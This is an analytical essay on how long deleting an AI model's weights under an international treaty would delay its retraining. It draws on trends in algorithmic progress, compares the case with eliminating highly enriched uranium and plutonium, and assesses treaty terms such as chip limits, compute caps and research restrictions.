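The figure for 2024 comes from Morales, in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the one for October 2025 from Willison, who notes that the resulting model slightly outperforms GPT-2. The last comes from the public leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), training code that he has kept updating. All the figures are for the full GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports a much lower price for the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Including that $20 in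 the series would show a sudden drop in cost that didn't happen.

The cost fell about 600-fold from 2019 to January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. The yearly factor was about 2.3 until 2024 and a little over 4 after that. The hardware has been the same since 2024, so the two factors in the formula can be separated for that period. Training time fell from 24 hours to 3.04, a yearly factor of about 3.8, while the hourly price fell from $28 to $24, a yearly factor of 1.1. The 3.8 slightly overstates *a*, because part of the gain comes from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer operations.

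The formula would have predicted this reasonably well over a year and a half but badly over seven years. Starting from $672 in mid-2024, it gives a January 2026 price of about $230 with the low rates and $27 with the central ones. The actual price was $73, about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Starting from $43,000 in 2019, it gives about $340 with the low rates and two cents with the central ones.

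### What a small, open model can't tell

Training an equivalent of GPT-2 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to Karpathy's documentation. Grok 4 took some twelve million times as much, and this difference could bias the comparison either way. Some efficiency gains grow with scale, so retraining costs may have fallen faster at the frontier than for GPT-2. But they may also have fallen faster for GPT-2, because at $73 an attempt, hundreds of people can try out ideas at full scale and keep whatever works. Nobody can do this with a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

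GPT-2 is also an unusually well-defined target, because OpenAI published the weights and anyone can measure exactly what a new model has to match. The target is a CORE score of 0.2565, which combines results from 22 fairly simple tests. In March 2026, switching to another public dataset helped cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in a single step. The new data may be better in general, or it may just suit those 22 tests. GPT-2 had none of the trial-and-error training that a recent model needs, so the series doesn't show how fast that part gets cheaper.

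The NanoGPT speedrun, which uses an even smaller model, shows that such rapid gains can come mostly from existing work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those 22 months, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction, or a factor of about 6.6 a year. Ideas taken directly from published papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, and adaptations of existing work for another factor of 3.0. New inventions account for a factor of only 1.6, or about 1.3 a year. The classification is one person's judgement, made with the help of an AI model.

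Much of the contest's rapid progress thus came from updating an old recipe. A state retraining a five-year-old model could likewise apply several years of published improvements at once. After that, it would progress only as fast as people found new ideas, which requires continued research. In a later study of the same contest, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that cost stayed constant, halving the training time would take about 70 such improvements and cost about $170,000. That is a small but real expense for a tiny model, and testing each idea at the frontier is far more expensive. An analyst who expects a treaty to end most of this research should not assume that progress would continue at the historical rate.

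### Where the calculation goes wrong

The most common mistake is to extend the curve too far. In the high case, training a model equivalent to Grok 4 costs $34 after five years and takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only four times as much computation as training a model equivalent to GPT-2. These figures are not credible, because the formula has no lower limit, and learning what Grok 4 can do must take some minimum amount of computation, though no one knows how much.

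A simple check on a forecast is to compare the total decline it requires with the largest decline observed over a reasonably long period. Scher's best-supported line covers a decline of about 150-fold. The state with 5,000 chips needs an eightfold decline before a one-year run is enough, so its dates are based on declines already observed. The holder of 16 chips needs a 2,500-fold decline, about sixteen times what the evidence covers. The 4.4 years in the table is therefore little more than an illustration, and an analyst should give it a very wide range.

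With only 16 H100s, memory is an obstacle as well as compute. Training in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its current adjustment, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that the software needs to compute the next adjustment. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of at most 80 billion parameters and in practice fewer. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each word, but it has 671 billion in total, and training it this way would require more than 130 H100s just to hold the numbers. Designs like this one save compute by using more memory, so someone with 16 chips can't take full advantage of them. Moving some of the numbers to ordinary server memory is possible but slows the run. A calculation based only on FLOP therefore overestimates what the smallest actors can do.

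For the largest clusters, preparation takes up much of the reconstitution time, so faster training shortens the total by a smaller proportion. Suppose that the original developer needs three months to get its data, software and chips ready and to test the result. On day one, reconstitution would take 235 days, of which 145 are training. One year later, at a rate of 3, training would take 48 days and the total would be 138. Training time would have fallen by two thirds, but the total by only about two fifths. After three years at a rate of 6, the formula gives a training run of 16 hours. This is unrealistic, because each adjustment of the weights has to wait for the previous one and a small run can't make good use of 100,000 chips. The total would still be about three months, and this delay is the lasting part of the deletion's effect on the developer, because better algorithms hardly reduce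 preparation time.

The calculation also depends on what counts as an equivalent model. Ho and colleagues report cases in which their single scale of capability fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a test of practical programming than its position on the scale implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, while some Claude models fell short of their predicted scores on a test with images. Two models with the same overall score can thus differ considerably in the ability a treaty covers. If a state needs a model that can break into defended networks, a cheap model with that ability may arrive earlier or later than one that matches Grok 4's average score. Finding the right date requires measuring the decline on tests of that ability, and few such series exist.

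The starting point is also too high if the developer of the deleted model wasted compute, as xAI may have done with Grok 4. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 wasn't considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its competitors' better methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so a rebuilder with comparable methods could perhaps start from 10²⁶ FLOP. The state with 5,000 chips would then need 19 months instead of 7.9 years if it started on the day of the deletion, and at a rate of 6, a one-year run would be enough after three months. For this state, choosing the wrong starting point changes the estimate more than confusing a rate of 3 with one of 6.

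Finally, the rate would probably differ among the three owners. Ho and colleagues assumed that compute requirements fall equally fast for small and large runs, and said they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving as a function of the size of the run, so a new method that reduces C operations to C/f(C) can save little at one scale and a lot at another. They infer that past progress has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. Leading laboratories also know their own unpublished techniques, which small groups can't use until someone publishes them.

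It is therefore better to give each actor its own rate. If the original developer progresses at a rate of 6 and the holder of 16 chips at 2, the developer still needs 24 days of training after one year, but the small holder's wait grows from 4.4 years to 11.3. If the small holder can distil a strong open-weight model, its rate may be closer to the developer's for a time. How long small actors must wait thus depends more on what others publish after the deletion than on the field's average pace.

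## How the case differs from destroying fissile material

Eliminating fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear weapon, is the standard example of a hard-to-reverse step in nuclear disarmament. It is an imperfect precedent for deleting weights. In both cases a state gives up the component that took the most effort to make, but fissile material has several properties that weights lack. The United States and Russia have also tried twice to eliminate large amounts of it, and neither attempt was fully irreversible.

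### Why the material is the hard part of a bomb

A warhead uses conventional explosives to compress a piece of fissile material until a chain reaction starts. *Defining Disarmament*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, explains that producing this material is so slow and expensive that it limits how many weapons a state can build. Machining it into parts takes little effort by comparison. Smashing a finished part achieves almost nothing, because the metal is as usable as before. Chemical treatment doesn't help either, because it can't turn one element into another.

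Only 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that weapons need. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is chemically identical but about 1% heavier. Enrichment plants use this difference in mass to raise the share of U-235. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% U-235. Weapons typically use about 90%, and uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

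Highly enriched uranium (HEU) can't be copied, so a second kilogram takes as much work to produce as the first, and every warhead uses some of it up. A state that secretly keeps a tenth of its HEU can build about a tenth as many weapons, whereas a laboratory that secretly keeps one of ten copies of a model still has the whole model and can copy it again.

Inspectors can also weigh the material and check that the amount entering a plant equals the amount leaving as product and waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies heavily on such accounting to make sure that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the agency can stop checking material that has become "practically irrecoverable". Nobody has formally defined the term, and attempts to agree on technical criteria have failed. But member states argued in 1964 that the test should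 be economic as well as technical. By that standard, material counts as eliminated once recovering it costs too much, even if it still exists.

### The uranium purchase agreement

A state can eliminate highly enriched uranium (HEU) by mixing it with uranium that contains little U-235 until the mixture is suitable only for reactors. The largest such programme by far was the US-Russian HEU Purchase Agreement, better known as "Megatons to Megawatts". The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013) credits the idea to Thomas Neff, who proposed it in 1991. The two governments signed the agreement in 1993, and the first shipment followed in 1995.

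By 2000, Russian plants were diluting 30 tonnes of HEU a year into about 900 tonnes of reactor fuel, according to the Arms Control Association. The American company USEC bought the fuel and supplied it to power plants. The last delivery reached Baltimore in December 2013. By then Russia had turned 500 tonnes of HEU into about 15,200 tonnes of fuel. By the usual estimate, this HEU was equivalent to 20,000 warheads, at 25 kilograms each.

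The accounting was precise enough that *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* (Thomas, 2013) could put the running total at 472.6 tonnes a few months before the program ended. Each country could monitor what happened to the material in the other. Russia also had a strong financial reason to continue, earning about $17 billion according to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal*. A laboratory has no similar incentive to delete a model, because deletion leaves it with nothing to sell.

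The programme ended at the agreed 500 tonnes. By then the United States had diluted more than 140 tonnes of its own HEU. A spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, asked why Russia should do more when no one else had done as much.

### How much of the work dilution undoes

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes the agreement as designed to "permanently eliminate" the excess uranium. Dilution alone doesn't achieve that, as a short calculation shows. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). An amount F of uranium, the feed, enters the plant. An enriched amount P leaves it as product, and a depleted amount T remains as tails. If f, p and t are the shares of U-235 in each, both the total mass and the mass of U-235 must balance:

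F = P + T and fF = pP + tT.

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% U-235 from natural uranium (0.711% U-235) and leaves tails with 0.3% U-235. It needs 218.2 kilograms of feed and produces 217.2 kilograms of tails, so the work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU. If it starts from reactor fuel with 4.4% U-235 instead, it needs 21.9 kilograms of feed, and the work is 1.758 + 20.88 × 5.771 − 21.88 × 2.808 ≈ 61 SWU.

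A state that still has the fuel can therefore recover its weapons uranium with just under a third of the original effort. It does not have to repeat the other 132 SWU, the work of enriching uranium from 0.7% to 4.4%. This first stage takes most of the work, even though 4.4% is much closer to 0.7% than to 90%, because the plant starts with more than 200 kilograms of uranium for each kilogram of final product. By the time it reaches 4.4%, it has set aside 90% of that mass.

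Two independent figures support the calculation. The formula gives 7.9 SWU for a kilogram of 5% uranium with tails of 0.25%, which matches the World Nuclear Association's number. It also implies that 900 tonnes of 4.4% fuel take about 5.4 million SWU and 9,000 tonnes of natural uranium to make. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia charged for similar amounts each year, 5.5 million SWU and about 9,000 tonnes.

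The work can fall below a third, because a state with plenty of fuel can extract less of the U-235 from each kilogram.

| Starting material | Share of U-235 left in the tails | Feed per kilogram of 90% uranium | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| Reactor fuel (4.4%) | 0.3% | 22 kg | 61 SWU |
| Reactor fuel (4.4%) | 2% | 37 kg | 32 SWU |

If Russia had stored the fuel at home, restoring all 500 tonnes would have taken about 30 million SWU. The World Nuclear Association puts Rosatom's capacity at 27.1 million SWU a year, so its plants could have done this in little more than a year. Shipping the fuel to the United States and burning it in reactors did more than dilution to make the step irreversible. The spent fuel contains some new plutonium, but it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste and is in another country.

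The enrichment plants remained in Russia. USEC kept buying reactor fuel from the same Russian supplier, but according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*, the fuel now came from commercial enrichment instead of warheads. Replacing the 500 tonnes by enriching natural uranium would take about 96 million SWU, a little over three and a half years of Rosatom's entire capacity.

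This is a theoretical minimum, because plants built to make reactor fuel are not arranged to make weapons uranium. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated two ways to make it in such plants, using a typical early centrifuge. An operator can pass the product through the same cascade (a group of linked centrifuges) again, or connect several cascades in series. He tested each method with natural uranium and with already enriched uranium, since a state that starts with reactor fuel has less enrichment left to do.

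### The dispute over plutonium

Plutonium is harder to eliminate because there is no plentiful, harmless isotope to dilute it with. A state can burn it as reactor fuel, which destroys part of it, changes the isotopic make-up of the rest and surrounds the rest with radioactive waste. The state can also mix the plutonium with another material and bury it, but this destroys none of it.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium each, enough in total for about 17,000 weapons, according to Reif's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (2016). Under a 2010 amendment, Russia would burn its share in fast-neutron reactors, while the United States would turn its share into fuel for ordinary reactors at a new plant in South Carolina. By 2015, the estimated lifetime cost of the American project had reached $51 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning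 Briefing* (2016). Diluting and burying the plutonium would cost $17 billion, and in 2016 the Obama administration announced a switch to this method.

President Putin objected to dilution that April. IPFM's *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016) quotes him as saying that it preserved the "breakout potential", because the United States could retrieve the plutonium and make it weapons-grade again. A Rosatom spokesman added that any chemical method is reversible and only a change in isotopic composition is irreversible. Russia also had a legal argument, because the agreement specified that the United States would burn its plutonium in reactors and allowed a change of method only by mutual consent.

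In *Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium*, Lyman and von Hippel (2016) found little technical merit in the objection. Plutonium from Russia's reactor would no longer be weapons-grade, but a state could still make weapons from it. Russia also planned to eventually separate it from the spent fuel and reuse it. They suggested that if Russia cared only about isotopes, the United States could blend its plutonium with several tonnes of lower-grade plutonium from Britain, which would cost much less than burning it.

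The US Department of Energy argued that digging up the buried plutonium and purifying it would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. CSIS, however, expects that a state could recover it within weeks, perhaps more cheaply and less conspicuously than it could make new plutonium in a reactor. Russia therefore had reason to worry about burial, but its own method was also reversible, so the two sides were arguing about how hard each method was to reverse.

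The agreement broke down over wider political disputes, not the merits of the two methods. In October 2016 Putin suspended it, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. Russia's conditions for resuming it were an end to sanctions, compensation for the damage they had caused and a smaller American military presence in eastern Europe. Russia formally renounced the agreement in October 2025.

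Sources disagree on whether the agreement was ever legally in force. TRT World's *Russia dumps plutonium disposition agreement with US* says it took effect in 2011. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it never did, because the Russian law ratifying it required official publication and the government never published it. IPFM's account is more convincing, since it explains why the 2025 law renounces the agreement itself but not the ratification law. Putin's 2016 decree ruled out any military use of the 34 tonnes, and that commitment seems to survive because the new law doesn't revoke it.

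The United States has also changed course. A May 2025 executive order stopped most of the dilution programme, which had sent its first plutonium for burial in 2022. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports negotiations with five companies that might use nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium for reactor fuel and research. IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) counts only about 7.1 of the 19.7 tonnes as weapons-grade, though some accounts describe all of it that way.

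Disposing of plutonium takes decades, so relations between the parties can collapse before they finish. Deleting model weights avoids this problem because it takes only days. Even full compliance with the plutonium agreement would have had a limited effect. *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), estimates that the 34 tonnes Russia agreed to dispose of were only a quarter of its weapons-grade plutonium. Eliminating part of a stock does little if the rest is more than enough, just as deleting a model does little if an equally capable open-weight model is available.

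### Whether enrichment gets cheaper too

Enrichment technology has improved, so a state that gave up its highly enriched uranium decades ago could replace it more cheaply today. Gaseous diffusion, developed during the Second World War, forces uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Gas centrifuges spin the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Laser enrichment uses light of a precise wavelength to selectively excite U-235.

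| Method | Period of commercial or large-scale use | Electricity per SWU |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1940s to 2010s | about 2,500 kWh |
| Gas centrifuge | since the 1960s | 40 to 50 kWh |
| Laser | none yet | no commercial plant to measure |

The move from diffusion to centrifuges cut electricity use about 50-fold. The two generations were roughly twenty years apart, so electricity use fell by a factor of about 1.22 a year. But many operators kept their old plants long after better technology was available. The Paducah diffusion plant in Kentucky operated commercially until 2013, according to the Belfer Center. If the 50-fold cut is spread over the period from the end of the Second World War to 2013, the yearly factor is only about 1.06.

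Centrifuges themselves have improved even more slowly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future* puts the output of American machines in the late 1970s at about 200 SWU a year each. The successors that began operating in 2010 produced about 350, an improvement of less than 2% a year. These machines were unusually large, so part of the gain came from size.

Lasers have not yet produced the next big saving in uranium enrichment, and no third generation of the technology is in commercial use more than sixty years after centrifuges were introduced. *Separating Isotopes With Lasers*, published in Los Alamos Science in the early 1980s, discussed lasers as a possible successor to diffusion and centrifuges. The Belfer Center described a planned American laser plant as approaching commercialisation after Paducah closed, but the World Nuclear Association still lists the method as under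 development.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Time to halve (or, for output, to double) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU, 1940s to 1960s | 1.22 | 3.5 years |
| Electricity per SWU, 1940s to 2013 | 1.06 | 12 years |
| Output per American centrifuge, late 1970s to 2010 | 1.02 | about 40 years |
| Training compute for a given capability, low rate | 2 | 12 months |
| Training compute for a given capability, central rate | 6 | 4.6 months |
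| Training compute for a given capability, high rate | 20 | 2.8 months |

Catch-up progress achieves a 50-fold saving in about two years and two months at the central rate, and in less than six years even at the low rate. The comparison also overstates the savings from better enrichment, because electricity is only part of the cost. It made up about 75% of production costs at American diffusion plants in 1980, according to Los Alamos Science. If electricity costs fall 50-fold and other costs stay the same, the total cost falls less than fourfold.

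Electricity per SWU corresponds to the price of compute, since it determines what each unit of work costs. It shouldn't be compared with catch-up progress, which reduces the amount of compute needed to train a given capability every year. Enrichment has no equivalent of that. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium with tails of 0.3% has taken 193 SWU since 1945, because the figure depends only on the concentrations. Better weapon design comes closest, since it lets a state build a bomb from less uranium, but it can't reduce the amount needed to almost nothing.

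Enrichment prices, like compute prices, can rise or fall. The World Nuclear Association reports spot prices per separative work unit of $160 in 2010, $60 in March 2016 and $92 in March 2022. Demand weakened after the Fukushima accident, but operators kept their centrifuges running because they are costly to stop and restart, which explains much of the early fall.

At $92 per separative work unit, the enrichment for 25 kilograms of weapons uranium would cost about $440,000, which almost any government could afford. But a government couldn't buy this service, because commercial plants make reactor fuel under international supervision. A state that wants weapons uranium has to control its own plant, whereas someone retraining a model can rent the chips.

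Cheaper enrichment has also made secret enrichment easier. A standard diffusion plant drew about 3,000 megawatts, as much as three large power stations produce. A centrifuge plant with the same enrichment capacity would need about 60, and one large enough for a single bomb a year would need far less. Catch-up progress in AI similarly lets a state train an equivalent model on a smaller cluster that inspectors are less likely to find.

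### Six points of comparison

| | Weapons uranium | Deleted model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each further kilogram takes another 193 SWU | Copying the weights takes hours and costs almost nothing |
| Accounting | Inspectors can weigh the stock and compare it with production records | Inspectors can't show that no copy remains |
| Scarcity of the input | Natural uranium is plentiful, enrichment capacity is scarce | Text is plentiful, advanced chips are scarce |
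| Surviving knowledge | The science is old and widely known, but some skills depend on practice | Code and notes record most of it, and engineers remember the rest |
| Surviving production plant | Russia kept its enrichment plants | The developer keeps its chips unless a treaty removes them |
| Yearly fall in cost | A factor of about 1.06 to 1.22 in electricity per SWU | A factor of 2 to 20 in training compute, apart from changes in price |

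Uranium accounting is also imperfect, because measurements have errors and a state can hide material before inspectors take the first inventory. But enrichment leaves physical waste that inspectors can compare with the declared output, while copying a file leaves none. Every kilogram of HEU made with tails of 0.3% leaves 217 kilograms of depleted uranium, which plants usually keep in large steel cylinders on site.

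The inputs for training AI are arguably scarcer than those for making fissile material, and so easier to control. Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan have all built small centrifuge plants, while a handful of companies dominate the production of advanced AI chips and their memory. A state that has lost its chips may find them harder to replace than centrifuges, at least if the supplier states cooperate.

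If suppliers do sell to the state, however, it can rebuild much faster. Urenco, one of the world's most experienced enrichment companies, approved an expansion of its Dutch plant in December 2023 and expected the first new centrifuges to start around 2027. An expansion in the United States was to take about two years. A frontier data centre takes four to twelve months to build, according to figures Finke collected. Removing chips therefore delays the state less than removing centrifuges does, unless the treaty also restricts new purchases.

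People keep their knowledge after uranium is diluted or model weights are deleted. That knowledge doesn't reduce the 193 separative work units (SWU) needed to produce each kilogram of highly enriched uranium, but better training methods learned since the deletion let AI engineers retrain a model with less compute than before.

### Weights as the stockpile, chips as the plant

These comparisons suggest that weights correspond to the stock of fissile material and chips to the enrichment plant. Removing only the stock therefore causes only a limited delay, which is roughly the work needed to replace it divided by the capacity to do that work. Replacing Russia's 500 tonnes would take 96 million SWU at 27.1 million SWU a year, or about three and a half years. Retraining a model the size of Grok 4 would take 347 million chip-hours on 100,000 chips, or 145 days. A state can lengthen either delay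 by giving up capacity.

The capacity to enrich uranium or train models is also hard to give up because enrichment plants and chips both do valuable civilian work, and only a small share of either is enough for a weapon or a modest training run. Enriching a year's fuel for a typical large reactor takes about 140,000 separative work units, as much as enriching the uranium for 29 warheads.

The analogy fails in several ways, most of which make deletion a weaker measure than the analogy suggests. Weights don't run out as a stock of material does, so deleting half the copies of a model makes no difference. The uranium agreement, by contrast, removed bomb material in proportion to the tonnes that Russia delivered, so even a half-finished programme would have made a real difference.

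The compute needed to replace a deleted model also shrinks, halving about once a year even at the low rate. By contrast, replacing Russia's 500 tonnes still took 96 million SWU ten years after the last shipment. Anyone who treats a cluster as an enrichment plant with fixed output will therefore underestimate what it can do later.

Distillation also has no equivalent in nuclear production. Owning a gram of weapons uranium doesn't help a state make the next gram, but a few gigabytes of a model's saved answers can reduce the compute needed to train another model. States also don't release HEU to the public, as some developers do with model weights. The closest parallel to an open-weight model is a store of reactor fuel, which lets its owner start with most of the enrichment already done. Russia shipped that fuel abroad, but nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

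A state with hidden highly enriched uranium can build a bomb without its enrichment plant, but a hidden copy of a model still needs chips to run. Treaty limits on chips therefore restrict the use of hidden copies as well as retraining, which partly makes up for the difficulty of accounting for weights. A few unmonitored chips could still run a hidden copy, but serving millions of users or running thousands of agents takes far more.

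Monitoring would also get harder over time after a model is deleted, whereas nuclear inspectors can eventually stop monitoring material that has become impractical to recover. Enrichment technology improves slowly, so they have little reason to reconsider. At a catch-up rate of 6, a training run that needs 5,000 chips on the day a model is deleted would need about 830 a year later and about 140 after two years, for a run of the same length. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters.

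## Treaty terms that make a deletion last longer

A treaty can slow this decline, but its drafters first need to know how much delay is enough. A deletion restrains a state that wants to withdraw only if

R > N + D,

where R is the reconstitution time, N is the notice period, and D is the time other states need to detect the rebuilding and respond to it.

The test assumes a bad case in which the state starts rebuilding in secret on the day it gives notice, and the other parties do nothing until the notice expires, perhaps because they hope to persuade it to stay. If R is shorter than N, the state has its model back by the day it leaves, so the deletion has achieved nothing.

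### Three and six months' notice

The NPT requires three months' notice to withdraw, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range missiles, required six months. The table applies three-month and six-month notice periods to the original developer from the earlier calculation, which has kept 100,000 H100s and wants to retrain a model the size of Grok 4. It again assumes three months for preparation and testing.

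| State gives notice | Catch-up progress per year | Reconstitution time | Left to detect and respond, 3 months' notice | Left to detect and respond, 6 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the deletion | any | 235 days | 145 days | 55 days |
| One year later | 2 | 162 days | 72 days | none |
| One year later | 6 | 114 days | 24 days | none |
| Three years later | 2 | 108 days | 18 days | none |
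| Three years later | 6 | 91 days | 1 day | none |

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. If nobody stalls, the parties could establish what is going on in about a week. But the Council can only call an inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres and leave the other to rely on its intelligence services.

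D includes the time other states take to respond as well as the time needed for detection. A cyberattack on a data centre could take effect within days, but sanctions rarely change a government's mind in 72 days. The other states could retrain the model themselves. With equally large clusters, they would finish later than the withdrawing state by however long they took to notice.

A long notice period helps only if monitoring continues throughout. The test assumes that the state can rebuild undetected during the notice period, so a longer period makes the test harder to pass. If inspectors stay in the state's data centres until the last day, the state can prepare data and software but can't start training. The other parties then have the whole notice period, plus roughly the length of the training run, to respond.

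### A draft treaty without deletion

The draft treaty is the most detailed example of terms that could accompany a deletion, though none of its fifteen articles requires anyone to delete a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also restricts research and limits clusters outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents.

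Members could keep running the models they have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and consider it impossible to stop people from using the published ones. Their only limit on these older models is a cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training. If a member breaks the rules, the Council can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, but the draft doesn't mention surrendering weights. A later MIRI post about states that refuse to join does mention destroying models in extreme cases, but as an action against a violator, not a duty of members.

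The plan omits deletion because of its timing. Its drafters want to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and they judge that the models of 2025 are safe to run. A treaty that came later or set a lower bar for danger would need an additional article on deletion, and its other terms would largely determine how long the deletion lasted.

### Limits on chips

Chip limits lengthen the training run proportionally, so a developer cut from 100,000 chips to 5,000 needs twenty times as long. Chips are therefore more like enrichment plants than a stockpile, because they determine how quickly a developer can replace the weights it deleted.

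The draft, however, doesn't limit how many chips a member may keep in monitored facilities. The Executive Council may cap the world's yearly chip production, with the stated aim of preventing a stockpile that would allow a quick breakout, but a developer that already owns 100,000 H100s keeps them. The main limit applies to a state that withdraws, which must hand over its chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit, or make them permanently inoperable, during a twelve-month notice period.

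If a state obeyed this rule, a deletion would hold for years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rule goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A government that leaves because it believes its survival is at stake has strong reasons to refuse. They also describe measures that need less cooperation when a state withdraws. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or make new chips stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. They could also place key data centres in third countries. But a government may be even less willing to accept a rival's off-switch than to accept inspectors, and it could try to disable the switch before announcing its withdrawal.

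Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would make a deletion last longest. The drafters estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against destruction because the world would lose the benefits of permitted AI, and because they expect monitoring to work.

Chip limits fail if a state hides chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Readers can compare these estimates with the number of H100s a state would need to retrain the Grok 4-sized model in one year.

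| Years after deletion | Chips needed at a rate of 2 | Chips needed at a rate of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| 1 | 19,800 | 6,600 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 4,900 | 180 |

At the central rate, a secret cluster of the necessary size is easy to detect at first, but detection becomes doubtful in about two years. At the low rate, the necessary cluster is still fairly large after three years.

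A state could also spread the training run over many small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same job, but inspectors would still have to discover this. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but says a competent adversary might evade the providers.

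### The cap on training runs

The cap has no effect on a state that has left the treaty. Its purpose is to stop members from legally retraining a deleted model while they are still inside. A model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times over the limit of 10²⁴, so an equivalent fits under the cap after

t = ln 500 / ln a

years, where a is the yearly rate of catch-up progress.

| Catch-up progress per year | Years until an equivalent needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it needs only 10²² FLOP |
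|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

To start a training run between the two thresholds, members must submit the code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The inspectors can refuse if they recognise an attempt to rebuild a deleted model. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week.

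The first column requires a 500-fold decline in compute, about three times the largest decline that Scher's best-supported trend line covers. The second requires a 50,000-fold decline and is only an illustration. Both assume that the state starts from random weights. A member could instead take a published model that predates the treaty and give it up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. If the agreement covers one narrow capability, that training might be enough to reach it much sooner.

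### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

To keep an equivalent model out of reach indefinitely, the compute cap has to fall as fast as the compute needed to train it. The draft treaty allows this but doesn't make it automatic. The head of its technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto. A member that wants to retrain a model can therefore let the change lapse by withholding its consent.

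A schedule written into the treaty would reverse this default, since members would then need a consensus to stop the cap from falling. If catch-up progress is a factor of a each year and the cap falls by a factor of s, the cap blocks an equivalent for ln 500 / ln(a/s) years. Even a schedule slower than catch-up progress roughly doubles the protection or better. If the parties choose a factor of 3, the cap holds for 9.0 years instead of 3.5 when the true rate of progress is 6, and for 5.2 years instead of 2.7 when it is 10.

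The limit on unmonitored clusters, sixteen H100s, is harder to lower. According to MIRI, that is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. If the limit also fell threefold each year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years, and inspectors would have to look for individual workstations. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they reject the idea on moral grounds even if it worked. This is one reason they would also restrict research. Another is their worry about sudden innovations.

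### Restrictions on research

Research restrictions are meant to reduce catch-up progress. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on distributed training and more efficient chips, so it would slow the fall in the price of compute too. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

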